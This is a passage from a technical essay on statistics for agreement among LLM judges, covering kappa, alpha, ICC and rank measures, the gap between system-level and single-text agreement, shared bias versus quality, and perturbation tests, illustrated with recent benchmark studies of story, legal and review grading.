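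Percentage agreement looks high partly because judges would often agree by chance. *ScholarPeer* (2026), which presents a system that writes peer reviews of scientific papers, reports that two of its judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the same choice in 77 per cent of pairwise comparisons. If each judge picked each side equally often and never declared a tie, they would agree half the time by chance, and 77 per cent would correspond to a κ of 0.54. The two judges' scores on a separate measure correlated at 0.66. Two Gemini models agreed more closely on both measures, at 88 per cent and 0.81.

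For scores on a scale, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, usually by making the penalty grow with the square of the distance between scores. Krippendorff's α, which appeared earlier for human readers, can also give partial credit for near misses, and it works with more than two judges and with missing scores. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores of the same text and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the table. X and Y are always three points apart, so with squared differences Dₒ is 9. Dₑ is 11.3, so α is 0.20.

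By convention, an α above 0.67 is acceptable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges from different companies score 200 outputs on each of several measures, and α was only 0.42 on one measure. It also reports the average Spearman correlation (ρ) between the judges, which helps explain a low α. If ρ is high, the judges differ mainly in severity, and subtracting each judge's average score largely fixes that. If ρ is also low, the judges disagree about which texts are better.

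### Correlation, rank agreement and intraclass correlation

Pearson's and Spearman's correlations ignore differences in how harshly judges score, so a high correlation doesn't prove that one judge can replace another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human annotators. Of these, 36 passed the first test, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators, but only 27 also passed a second test based on κ.

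Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of texts that two judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. X and Z put 13 of the 15 pairs of stories in the same order and 2 in the opposite order, so τ is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. τ is usually lower than Pearson's r on the same data. For bell-shaped scores, r is about sin(πτ/2), so the τ of 0.31 that Tutone and colleagues found between their judge and human readers on elaboration would be an r of roughly 0.47. That is still weak, but stronger than 0.31 suggests when compared with other studies' r values.

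Kendall's W measures rank agreement across a whole panel. If m judges rank the same items without ties and their average Spearman correlation is ρ̄, then W = (1 + (m − 1)ρ̄)/m. The three judges in the example have an average ρ of 0.92 and a W of 0.95. W can't be negative, and for unrelated judges it averages 1/m, so a W of 0.25 from four judges means no agreement.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the texts. The absolute-agreement version is V_texts/(V_texts + V_judges + V_rest), where V_judges is the variance due to differences in the judges' severity and V_rest is the remaining variance. For X and Y these variances are 3.5, 4.5 and 0, which gives 0.44. This is higher than α because the ICC treats the two judges as a sample from a wider population, while α uses only the scores in the table. The consistency version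 leaves out V_judges and is 1.00 for X and Y.

Papers also report the ICC either for a single judge or for the average of k judges, and the second is always higher when agreement is positive. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one judge has a reliability of R₁, the average of k judges has a reliability of kR₁/(1 + (k − 1)R₁). Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, o3 and GPT-5.4 to judge inventions that combine two unrelated ideas. They report ICCs of 0.48 to 0.67 for the average of the three, which is fair to good on a common scale. The formula implies that a single judge would have an ICC of only 0.24 to 0.40. The distinction also matters for human raters. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single raters reached 0.49 to 0.55, and only their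 average was acceptably reliable.

### Ranking systems and scoring single texts

Agreement figures are usually highest when judges rank the models that wrote the texts by their average scores. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), 23 models answered 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judgeships, and four LLM judges scored the answers against the examiners' official rubrics. The judges' rankings of the models had a Kendall's W of 0.984, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.98, and Kendall's τ was at least 0.897 for every pair of judges.

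These figures don't say how closely the judges agreed on any single answer. To see why, suppose that the systems' true averages have variance V_s. Individual texts vary around their system's average by V_t in a way both judges pick up, and each judge adds departures of its own with variance V_e. The correlation between two judges on single texts is then

(V_s + V_t)/(V_s + V_t + V_e),

and on averages of n texts per system it is

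(V_s + V_t/n)/(V_s + V_t/n + V_e/n).

With variances of 1, 1 and 4, the correlation is 0.33 on single texts and 0.95 on averages of 74 texts. The correlation rises because averaging removes most of the judges' text-by-text disagreement, not because the judges are any better. Averaging would not remove a judge's consistent preference for one system's style.

The spread in quality among the systems matters as much as the number of texts. If an evaluator drops the weak systems and V_s falls from 1 to 0.05, the correlation on averages of 74 texts falls from 0.95 to 0.54. Averages on Magis-Bench range widely, from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, but the seven models in 9th to 15th place all average between 4.00 and 4.41. For those seven, the published scores give a W of 0.54, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.39. Gemini 3 Pro ranks Kimi K2.5 last of the seven, while Claude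 Opus 4.5 ranks it second.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows the same effects. LLM judges and people rated 300 responses for qualities such as boldness and verbosity. Their ratings of single responses correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the quality, and agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. Even the single-response correlations may overstate agreement, because the researchers chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of scores.

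Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues found modest agreement among their three judges on single items. When they kept only the items on which all three agreed, the ranking of 21 models barely changed (ρ = 0.945), though the order of the top eight changed more (ρ = 0.79).

A developer who wants to rank very different models can rely on system-level agreement. Choosing between two versions of the same model requires agreement among systems of similar quality, and picking the best of ten stories by score requires agreement on single texts.

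### Agreement within each prompt

Pooling stories from different prompts can also inflate text-level agreement, because some prompts lead to better stories than others. Suppose that two judges each score three stories written to an easy prompt and three written to a hard one. On the easy prompt, the first judge gives 7, 8 and 9 and the second gives 9, 8 and 7. On the hard prompt, the first gives 3, 4 and 5 and the second gives 5, 4 and 3. Their scores correlate at 0.71 across all six stories because both judges score the easy-prompt stories higher. Within each prompt, the correlation is −1 because they rank the stories in opposite orders.

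An evaluator can measure agreement within prompts by subtracting each judge's average for a prompt from its scores on that prompt, then correlating the remainders across all the texts. Another way is to calculate τ separately for each prompt and average the results, in which case the evaluator should report how many prompts dropped out because a judge gave every text the same score. If each prompt has stories from both strong and weak systems, the within-prompt figure may still mostly reflect the difference between systems. Subtracting each judge's average for each system as well shows whether the judges agree on which of a system's stories are better.

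*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement by comparing judges' preferences between pairs of responses. Five judges scored ten responses to each of 95 creative prompts, which gives 45 pairs per prompt and 4,275 in all. For each pair, the researchers checked whether two judges had the same preference, opposite preferences or a tie. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the researchers correctly resample whole prompts for their confidence intervals.

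The judges' overall agreement depended on what they were scoring. Krippendorff's α was 0.65 for novelty, 0.59 for quality and 0.39 for the diversity of a set of ten responses. Agreement also varied between pairs of judges. On novelty, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had weighted kappas of 0.81 to 0.82 with one another, and over 96 per cent of their scores were within a point of each other. Pairs that included the smaller GPT-5.4-nano had kappas of 0.50 to 0.62. A single α for the panel doesn't show this difference, so it should be reported with the table of pairwise figures.

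### When a judge contradicts itself

The same model can give the same text different scores on different runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings, and used Krippendorff's α to measure each judge's agreement with itself.

| Judge | Does the summary match its source? | Which conversation is better? |
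|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These models are now old, but the problem they illustrate is general. Random variation in each judge's scores lowers its correlation with every other judge, so two judges with very similar standards can appear to disagree. If we treat the last column as reliabilities, single-run verdicts from DeepSeek and Qwen would correlate at only about √(0.51 × 0.56) = 0.53 even if the two judges had identical standards.

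Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without this variation:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of judge 1 × reliability of judge 2).

Suppose two judges correlate at 0.50, and repeat runs correlate at 0.70 for the first judge and 0.80 for the second. The correlation corrected for run-to-run noise is 0.50/√(0.70 × 0.80) = 0.67. The evaluator can test this estimate by averaging three runs of each judge. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these reliabilities should rise to 0.88 and 0.92, and the observed correlation between the judges should rise to about 0.60. If it stays at 0.50, something is wrong with the estimate.

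The corrected correlation describes how similar the judges' underlying standards are. The uncorrected correlation describes the scores an evaluator actually has, so it is the one to use when calculating what a panel of single runs is worth. The correction assumes that the random variation in one judge's scores is unrelated to that in the other's. With low reliabilities and few texts, it can give impossible results. For example, an observed correlation of 0.50 becomes 1.11 when both judges have a reliability of 0.45.

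Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero removes most of the variation between runs without making the scores more accurate. The judge repeats one answer even when another was almost as likely. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a temperature of zero lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run, while a majority vote over three runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Reliability measured at temperature zero will be close to 1, so the correction will have almost no effect. Rewording the prompt or changing the order of the texts between runs gives a more realistic estimate of reliability.

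Researchers also use the correction to allow for noise in human ratings, but it can't show whether they chose the right people as raters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with the experts and crowd workers who rated the SummEval collection of news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so correcting for noise did not explain the gap.

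### What rubric scores add

When judges score several criteria, an evaluator can also measure how closely each judge's scores on different criteria agree. If they agree too closely, the judge is scoring a single overall impression instead of the separate criteria.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The judges compared each answer with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Complete answers are often not concise, so correlations this high suggest that the judges hardly distinguished between the criteria.

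The researchers then tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its five criterion scores. The scores left 26 per cent of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Some of the unexplained variance may come from the software, which recorded any verdict it couldn't read as "no preference". All four judges are also now outdated. But when the researchers converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, the criteria explained nearly all the variance in the ratings. This is another example of the system-level effect, in which a leaderboard can look orderly even if the individual verdicts behind it mostly don't follow the rubric.

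If two judges both collapse the rubric into one overall judgment, their agreement will be similar on every criterion, and agreement figures for five criteria will provide little more information than a figure for one. A simple check is to remove a required element from a story and score it again. The score for that element should fall, while the score for, say, dialogue quality should stay about the same.

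Conversely, judges can agree on each quality and still disagree about which text is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges all found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful. Yet the 19 split 8 to 11 on which plan was better overall.

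| Response pairs | Agreement on attributes | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,013 | 88.2% | 74.0% |
| 11,524 selected for disagreement | 84.3% | 49.8% |

We can learn almost nothing about the judges from the 49.8 per cent, because Cao and colleagues selected pairs where at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict were in the minority. If all 21 judges give a definite verdict, the split must be between 7 to 14 and 10 to 11, so between 53 and 48 per cent of judge pairs must agree. The 84.3 per cent is the informative number in that row, and the top row is the better guide to ordinary data.

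The attribute figures also somewhat overstate agreement. In their main analysis, Cao and colleagues count an attribute only when each judge chooses the same response in both presentation orders, which leaves out the close calls. The average also hides differences between attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5 per cent of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2 per cent on which was more factually accurate.

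There is good evidence that the judges weigh attributes differently. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute counted towards each judge's overall choices. Estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.91 or higher for the same judge, but the average correlation between different judges was 0.61. When the researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to reference labels, average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. An evaluator with a few hundred human preferences could refit the weights in the same way, or could simply choose weights and publish them.

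Judges also agree more when they share their input. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), four judges score solutions to a creative task from the same extracted evidence, and their scores vary less than with other methods. But none of the four judges can consider evidence that the extraction missed.

### Lech Mazur's story-writing benchmark

Lech Mazur's *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark V4* uses both a panel and a rubric, and includes several checks on them. Each of 23 models wrote about 400 stories of 600 to 800 words, and seven graders from seven companies scored every story on 18 questions. Eight questions cover craft, such as plot, character and prose, and make up 60 per cent of the score. The other ten cover how well the story uses its required elements. The overall score is the square of the weighted average of the square roots of the question scores, which gives low scores more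 influence. With equal weights, a 9 and a 4 combine to 6.25, while their plain average is 6.5.

Mazur archived this version in April 2026 and switched to pairwise comparison. The scores Epoch AI preserves come from an earlier version with 16 questions and shorter stories.

Craft and element scores correlated at 0.836, but this compares two parts of the same grader's scoring, not different graders. Mazur argues that the element questions are easier to grade reliably, and that the consistency between the two parts suggests that "something real is being measured". That is possible, since a model that writes well may also work a required object neatly into the plot, but a collapsed rubric would give the same result. The figure also pools 47,600 gradings from different graders and models, so the correlation rises when a harsh grader gives low marks on both parts or a weak model receives them.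 Calculating it for one grader and one model at a time would remove both effects.

Mazur measures agreement between graders in three ways: on whole stories, on each question, and on the pattern of a story's strengths and weaknesses. For the third, he subtracts each grader's average score for a story from that grader's 18 scores for it, then correlates the remainders between graders. Two graders who both rate a story highly, but for different reasons, would agree on the first measure but not the third.

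Graders can disagree widely about a single story. Their scores for one story by Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 2.53 to 7.98, a spread of 5.45 points. That is about twice the 2.73-point gap between the best and worst of the 23 models, whose average scores ran from 5.78 to 8.51.

The ranking of models is much steadier. Mazur recalculated it seven times, leaving out a different grader each time, and no model moved more than three places. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades, Qwen 3 Max rose from 12th to 9th and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 7th to 10th, in a part of the table where six models score within 0.13 points of one another. Without Gemini 3 Pro's grades, the top two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro, changed places.

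Leaving out one grader is a mild test, because the two rankings still share six graders. If seven graders gave unrelated scores with the same spread, the average of all seven would still correlate at √(6/7) = 0.93 with the average of any six. Pires and colleagues ran the same check with four judges and found a τ of at least 0.976. Unrelated judges would have produced about 0.67, so their result is better than chance, but by less than it would be if chance were zero. Splitting the panel into two groups that share no judges and comparing their rankings is a stricter test and needs no new scores.

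## Telling shared judgement from shared error

Even two groups of judges with no members in common can produce the same ranking because they share a bias, such as one toward ornate prose. Their ordinary scores aren't enough to tell whether they are right. Checking this requires either human ratings or a controlled change to the texts that should not affect a fair score.

### Three parts of a score

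We can write a judge's score for a story as

score = quality + shared bias + private noise.

Quality is the average rating the chosen readers would give if there were enough of them to cancel out individual quirks. Shared bias is a departure from that average common to all the judges on the same story, such as two extra points for ornate prose. Private noise is everything peculiar to one judge, including both chance variation between runs and lasting quirks.

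Assume the three parts are uncorrelated, one judge's private noise is unrelated to another's, and the variances of the parts add to 1. The correlation between two judges is then the quality variance plus the bias variance. Each judge's validity is the square root of the quality variance. The error correlation, which is the correlation between the two judges' departures from the human reference, is the bias variance divided by the sum of the bias and noise variances.

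| | Panel with mostly shared bias | Panel with mostly quality |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Variance from shared bias | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Variance from private noise | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Validity of one judge | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Error correlation | 0.625 | 0.40 |

An evaluator who has only the judges' scores sees a correlation of 0.70 either way. Scoring more stories would give a more precise estimate of that correlation, and adding judges of the same kind would produce more correlations of 0.70, but neither would show how much of the correlation comes from quality and how much from bias. If some judges have more of the bias than others, factor analysis may find two common patterns in the scores, but it can't show which one the readers would call quality.

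*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and models, accounts for this ambiguity by estimating the probability that a label is correct together with the probability that the judges share a persistent bias. It updates both as new judgements arrive, so agreement alone doesn't rule out either explanation.

The assumption that bias and quality are uncorrelated often fails. For example, judges may reward length in a set of stories where the longer ones are better. We can restore the assumption by counting the part of the preference that correlates with the readers' ratings as quality, and only the rest as bias. But the split then depends on the sample. In a set where long stories are no better than short ones, the same preference for length is entirely bias. An error correlation measured on one set may therefore not hold for another.

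### What human ratings add

When human ratings are available, the obvious way to calculate an error correlation is to subtract the readers' average from each judge's score and correlate the differences, but this can go wrong in two ways.

The judges may use the scale differently from the readers. If readers' scores run from 2 to 9 and every judge stays between 6 and 8, all the judges will seem to overrate the worst stories and underrate the best ones, and their errors will correlate for that reason alone. The partial correlation avoids this:

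error correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₕr₂ₕ) / √((1 − r₁ₕ²)(1 − r₂ₕ²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two judges, and r₁ₕ and r₂ₕ are their correlations with the human reference. For the panel with mostly shared bias, this gives (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.625, as in the table.

Noise in the human ratings is harder to deal with. If a reader happens to dislike a story that most people enjoy, every judge will look too generous on that story. Suppose quality accounts for 0.7 of the variance in the judges' scores and private noise for 0.3, with no shared bias. If we compare these judges with a single reader whose ratings have a noise variance of 0.5, the subtracted errors correlate at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, the same as for the badly biased panel. The partial correlation is 0.49, which is also far from the true value of zero.

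The agreement triple is a better guide because it also measures the readers' noise. It consists of three average correlations, all on the same texts: between two judges, between two readers, and between a judge and a reader. Each correlation must compare the scores of two individuals, not group averages.

If the judges share no bias, their correlation with quality is the square root of the judge-judge figure. A reader's correlation with quality is the square root of the human-human figure. The judge-human figure should then be about

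√(judge-judge × human-human).

This is Spearman's correction for attenuation, rearranged and applied to whole groups. With readers who correlate at 0.50, both panels in the table should reach a correlation of √(0.70 × 0.50) = 0.59 with the readers if their agreement comes entirely from quality. The panel whose agreement comes mostly from quality would reach 0.50, and the one whose agreement comes mostly from shared bias would reach 0.32.

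A shortfall can arise because the judges reward something readers ignore, or because they all miss something readers value. Both count as shared bias, and the triple doesn't distinguish between them.

### Five judges and three readers

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the triple on answers to questions in eight Indian languages. The answers concern health, money and everyday life, so they are a long way from fiction. Three readers scored each of 1,182 answers, as did five judges: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. (The full study has 42 judges, but the other 37 scored only a separate collection of medical answers.)

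The task quality criterion is whether the answer meets requirements that a reader can check. Linguistic acceptability is whether a native speaker would find the answer grammatical and natural, and hallucination is whether it contains unsupported content. The last two columns below follow from the other three by the formulas above, assuming the five judges are interchangeable.

| Criterion | Judge-judge | Human-human | Judge-human | Judge-human if no shared bias | Implied error correlation |
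|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as closely as the readers did, but a judge and a reader correlated at only 0.207, which is 58 per cent of the human-human figure. The judges' agreement with one another therefore does not show that they could replace the readers. On task quality, the judge-human figure was 88 per cent of the human-human one.

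The implied error correlations are nearly the same on all three criteria. But quality explains much more of the variance in the judges' scores on task quality, the checkable criterion, than on linguistic acceptability (about 37 per cent against 12 per cent). An evaluator therefore needs a validity figure as well as an error correlation.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the judges with held-out readers. They correlated each reader with the average of the other two, and each judge with the same two-reader average. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations:

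| Criterion | One reader | One judge, on average | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hallucinations | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Without this matching, the judges would have looked better than people on task quality, because their correlation with the average of all three readers was 0.519, while the readers' correlation with one another was 0.474. In the matched comparison, only the best single judge beat a held-out reader, and only on task quality.

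The average of five judges beat a single reader on task quality but fell short on hallucinations and linguistic acceptability. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would be enough on those two criteria, but they assume that each added judge brings about 0.6 times the improvement of the one before. Gains from averaging usually shrink more slowly. By the standard formula for averages, about eight judges like these would match a single reader on hallucinations, though a panel of any size would still fall slightly short on linguistic acceptability. The shared bias is real, but the claim of a hard limit is less well supported than the triple itself.

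The medical answers lack the human-human part of the triple, because the released data merge the readers into one pool. On 405 of these answers, 14 judges correlated at 0.180 with one another and at 0.093 with the human ratings. Without a human-human correlation, we cannot tell whether the low judge-human correlation comes from poor judges, noisy readers or both.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to stories. The checkable category has only one criterion, and Mukherjee and colleagues count hallucinations as subjective even though a reader could check many of them. The results also varied by language. The gap between judge-judge and judge-human agreement was 0.227 in Bengali and 0.005 in Telugu.

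Repeating the calculation on fiction will take more texts than a basic check of one judge. With 100 texts, a single correlation near 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.19, which is larger than the gap between 0.207 and 0.36. Averaging over several judges and readers narrows the margin somewhat. When Mukherjee and colleagues split the 405 medical answers in half, there was little agreement between the halves on which judges did better than chance.

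### Literature reviews

A second comparison uses literature reviews, where structure and originality matter more. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people who had written papers on AI to compare drafts in their own areas. These experts saw two drafts side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and compared them on each of five criteria. Qwen3-235B judged 500 of the same pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as a second judge to measure agreement between models.

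| Criterion | Expert-expert | Judge-judge | Judge-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.586 |
| Support for claims | 0.556 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| Structure | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.598 |
| Research suggestions | 0.556 | 0.739 | 0.620 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.606 |

The judges agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time on every criterion, whether or not the experts agreed among themselves. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judges share a preference for polish and a familiar style. Their best evidence is the result for overall usefulness, where the experts agreed with one another on 86 per cent of verdicts, so noise in the experts' ratings can't explain why Qwen matched them so poorly.

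The columns aren't fully comparable, however. When an expert called a pair a tie or rejected both drafts, the judge received half a point whatever it had chosen, which pulls the last column towards 0.5. If experts did either on half of the pairs, a judge that was right on 70 per cent of the others would score 0.60. All the experts' figures are also multiples of one thirty-sixth (31/36 for overall usefulness, 20/36 for support for claims), which suggests that they may come from as few as 36 comparisons.

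The rankings don't depend on that scoring rule, and they differ sharply. The experts' votes placed drafts by human authors first among ten sources, but Qwen placed them eighth and GPT-5.2 first. Tutone and colleagues found a similar preference for AI-written stories in their Llama judge.

But other judges agreed more closely with the experts on overall usefulness. The Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the sources and the experts' was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So Qwen's errors were at least partly its own or common to weaker models. On support for claims, though, GPT-5.4 did worse than Qwen, at 0.37 against 0.44. All these correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten sources.

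Zhao and colleagues also gave each judge examples chosen to suit the pair it was judging, including expert verdicts on similar drafts and research gaps that human authors had identified. On overall usefulness, the correlation rose to 0.79 for Qwen, 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the same number of randomly chosen examples, Qwen reached only 0.63. At least some of the shared error therefore arose because the judges had not been given a standard that the right examples could supply.

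### When the human graders disagree

Human readers sometimes hold two different standards, although we have so far treated the human reference as a single standard with noise around it. When they do, judges can agree with one another because they all apply the same one of the two.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 LLM judges grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Each grader had the same question, official grading rules, model answer and essay. The examiners largely agreed on 12 of the answers. In the other three, the candidate had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules give 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies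 when that citation is missing.

One examiner gave the three disputed answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano's scores, 1, 5.5 and 0.5, came close to the strict examiner's. No judge gave low marks to all three answers.

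On all 15 answers, Krippendorff's α was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. The judges appeared more consistent almost entirely because they did not reproduce the strict examiner's view.

Averaging the examiners' scores would hide this. The examiners gave one disputed answer 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. The three leading judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, so they would look very accurate if compared with the average, even though no examiner gave that score.

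This is weak evidence for a general rule. The three disputed answers all respond to the same question and omit the same citation, so they are effectively one dispute. The 22 judges on the lenient side weren't especially consistent either, with an α of 0.56 over the 15 answers. And agreeing with two of three trained examiners is not clearly an error. The same thing could still happen with fiction. If half the readers love a story's ambiguous ending and half hate it, a unanimous 7 from the panel reflects either the judges' own shared taste or a compromise between the two groups of readers.

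### Changing something that shouldn't matter

An evaluator can detect bias without human ratings by changing only something irrelevant to the text's quality and having the judges score it again. Any consistent change in the score is bias. If all the judges' scores move in the same direction, the bias is shared.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, varied the author labels that judges saw. They took 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles. People and models then chose which of two passages better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. In a second experiment, 14 models each judged passages by every model in the group, again paired with Queneau's.

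The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's passage.

| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's passages | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Overall, every model favoured passages labelled as human-written, but the size of the bias varied. In the 14 by 14 matrix of evaluators and creators, the shift for individual combinations ranged from −6.7 to +70 points. Queneau's fame might have contributed to the shift, because the label read "Human-written, by Queneau". Haverals and Martin therefore also tested plain "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" labels, and "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The shift was similar each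 time.

One exercise has an answer key. It asks for a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case *e*, so anyone can check the result. GPT-4's attempt contained nine *e*s, yet GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter. The models chose this attempt 29 per cent of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64 per cent of the time when it was labelled as human-written. Among people, the share fell from 39 to 18 per cent, although only about 30 people saw each version.

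The models' explanations changed with their choices. Haverals and Martin compared the same model's verdicts and explanations for the same two passages under true and swapped labels. The verdict flipped in 32.5 per cent of 5,846 cases. When it did, the explanation nearly always reversed its assessment on at least one criterion to support the other passage. For example, Wright's heavily phonetic Cockney was described as a "deep commitment" to the accent when labelled human and "nearly incomprehensible" when labelled AI. A convincing explanation is therefore no evidence that a judge has avoided the bias.

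The human result also matters for the agreement triple, because people shifted in the same direction as the models. If an evaluator showed authors' names to both readers and judges, their shared prejudice would raise judge-human agreement and be mistaken for shared judgement of quality. A controlled change can reveal a bias that readers share with the judges, which human ratings can't.

Hiding the author's name removes this bias, so the 25.8 points don't measure how biased a normal blind evaluation is. Other biases can be tested under blind scoring. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of two answers and, in a separate test, added a harmless stock passage. Stronger judges were less biased on both tests, but none was free of bias. Reversing the order changed 32 per cent of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12 to 15 per cent from the stronger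 MiniMax models. The measured bias from padding was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

An overall rate of changed verdicts doesn't show whether the judges share the bias, because each may change its mind about different texts. To find out, an evaluator can calculate how much each judge's score for each text changed:

1. Score every original text twice, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
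2. Score the altered version and subtract the average of the two original scores.
3. Average the changes across texts for each judge. If the averages have the same sign and are larger than chance variation, the judges share a general bias.
4. Correlate the changes between judges. A positive correlation means that the alteration affects them most on the same texts. For this step, give each judge its own run of the originals, so that its chance variation stays separate from the other judges'.

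The method depends on choosing a change that is irrelevant to quality. For Text A, an evaluator could rename Dunmore, switch to American spelling or add a false byline. Adding two similes about the dusk would change the story, so it might deserve a lower score. To test for a bias towards ornate prose, the evaluator also needs readers to rate both versions, and should compare the average change in the judges' scores with the average change in the readers'. The method also misses any bias that nobody thought to test for.

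### Checks without any human ratings

Disagreement between judges can reveal that at least one of them falls short of a required accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that detects this by logic alone. Suppose an evaluator requires each of two judges to be right on at least 80 of 100 pairs, and they disagree on 50. On each of those 50 pairs, one judge must be wrong, so at least one of the two has made 25 or more mistakes and fails the requirement. The alarm doesn't identify which judge it is.

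Agreement gives no such proof. If the two judges agree on all 100 pairs, both could be right every time or wrong every time.

Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the alarm with 25 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people and GPT-4 had compared, but the example doesn't hold. The published counts allow an answer key, with 7 wins for the first answer, 13 for the second and 5 ties, that makes both graders more than half right on each of the three possible verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no such key exists. The principle is still sound, but it assumes that each pair has a correct verdict, and a pair of well-written stories may not have one.

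*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that pass-or-fail scores can rank systems correctly without human ratings if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for every system and passes good work more often than bad. With three or more score levels, those assumptions are generally not enough, even with unlimited data.

Shared bias breaks the condition about equal error rates. Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good stories and 30 per cent of bad ones. A system whose stories are good 60 per cent of the time will have a pass rate of 66 per cent, and one whose stories are good 40 per cent of the time will have a pass rate of 54 per cent. If the weaker system writes ornate prose and the judge therefore passes 60 per cent of its bad stories, its pass rate rises to 72 per cent, above the stronger system's. No one could detect the mistake from the pass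 rates alone. Vossler and colleagues suggest varying the assumptions and reporting how much the ranking changes.

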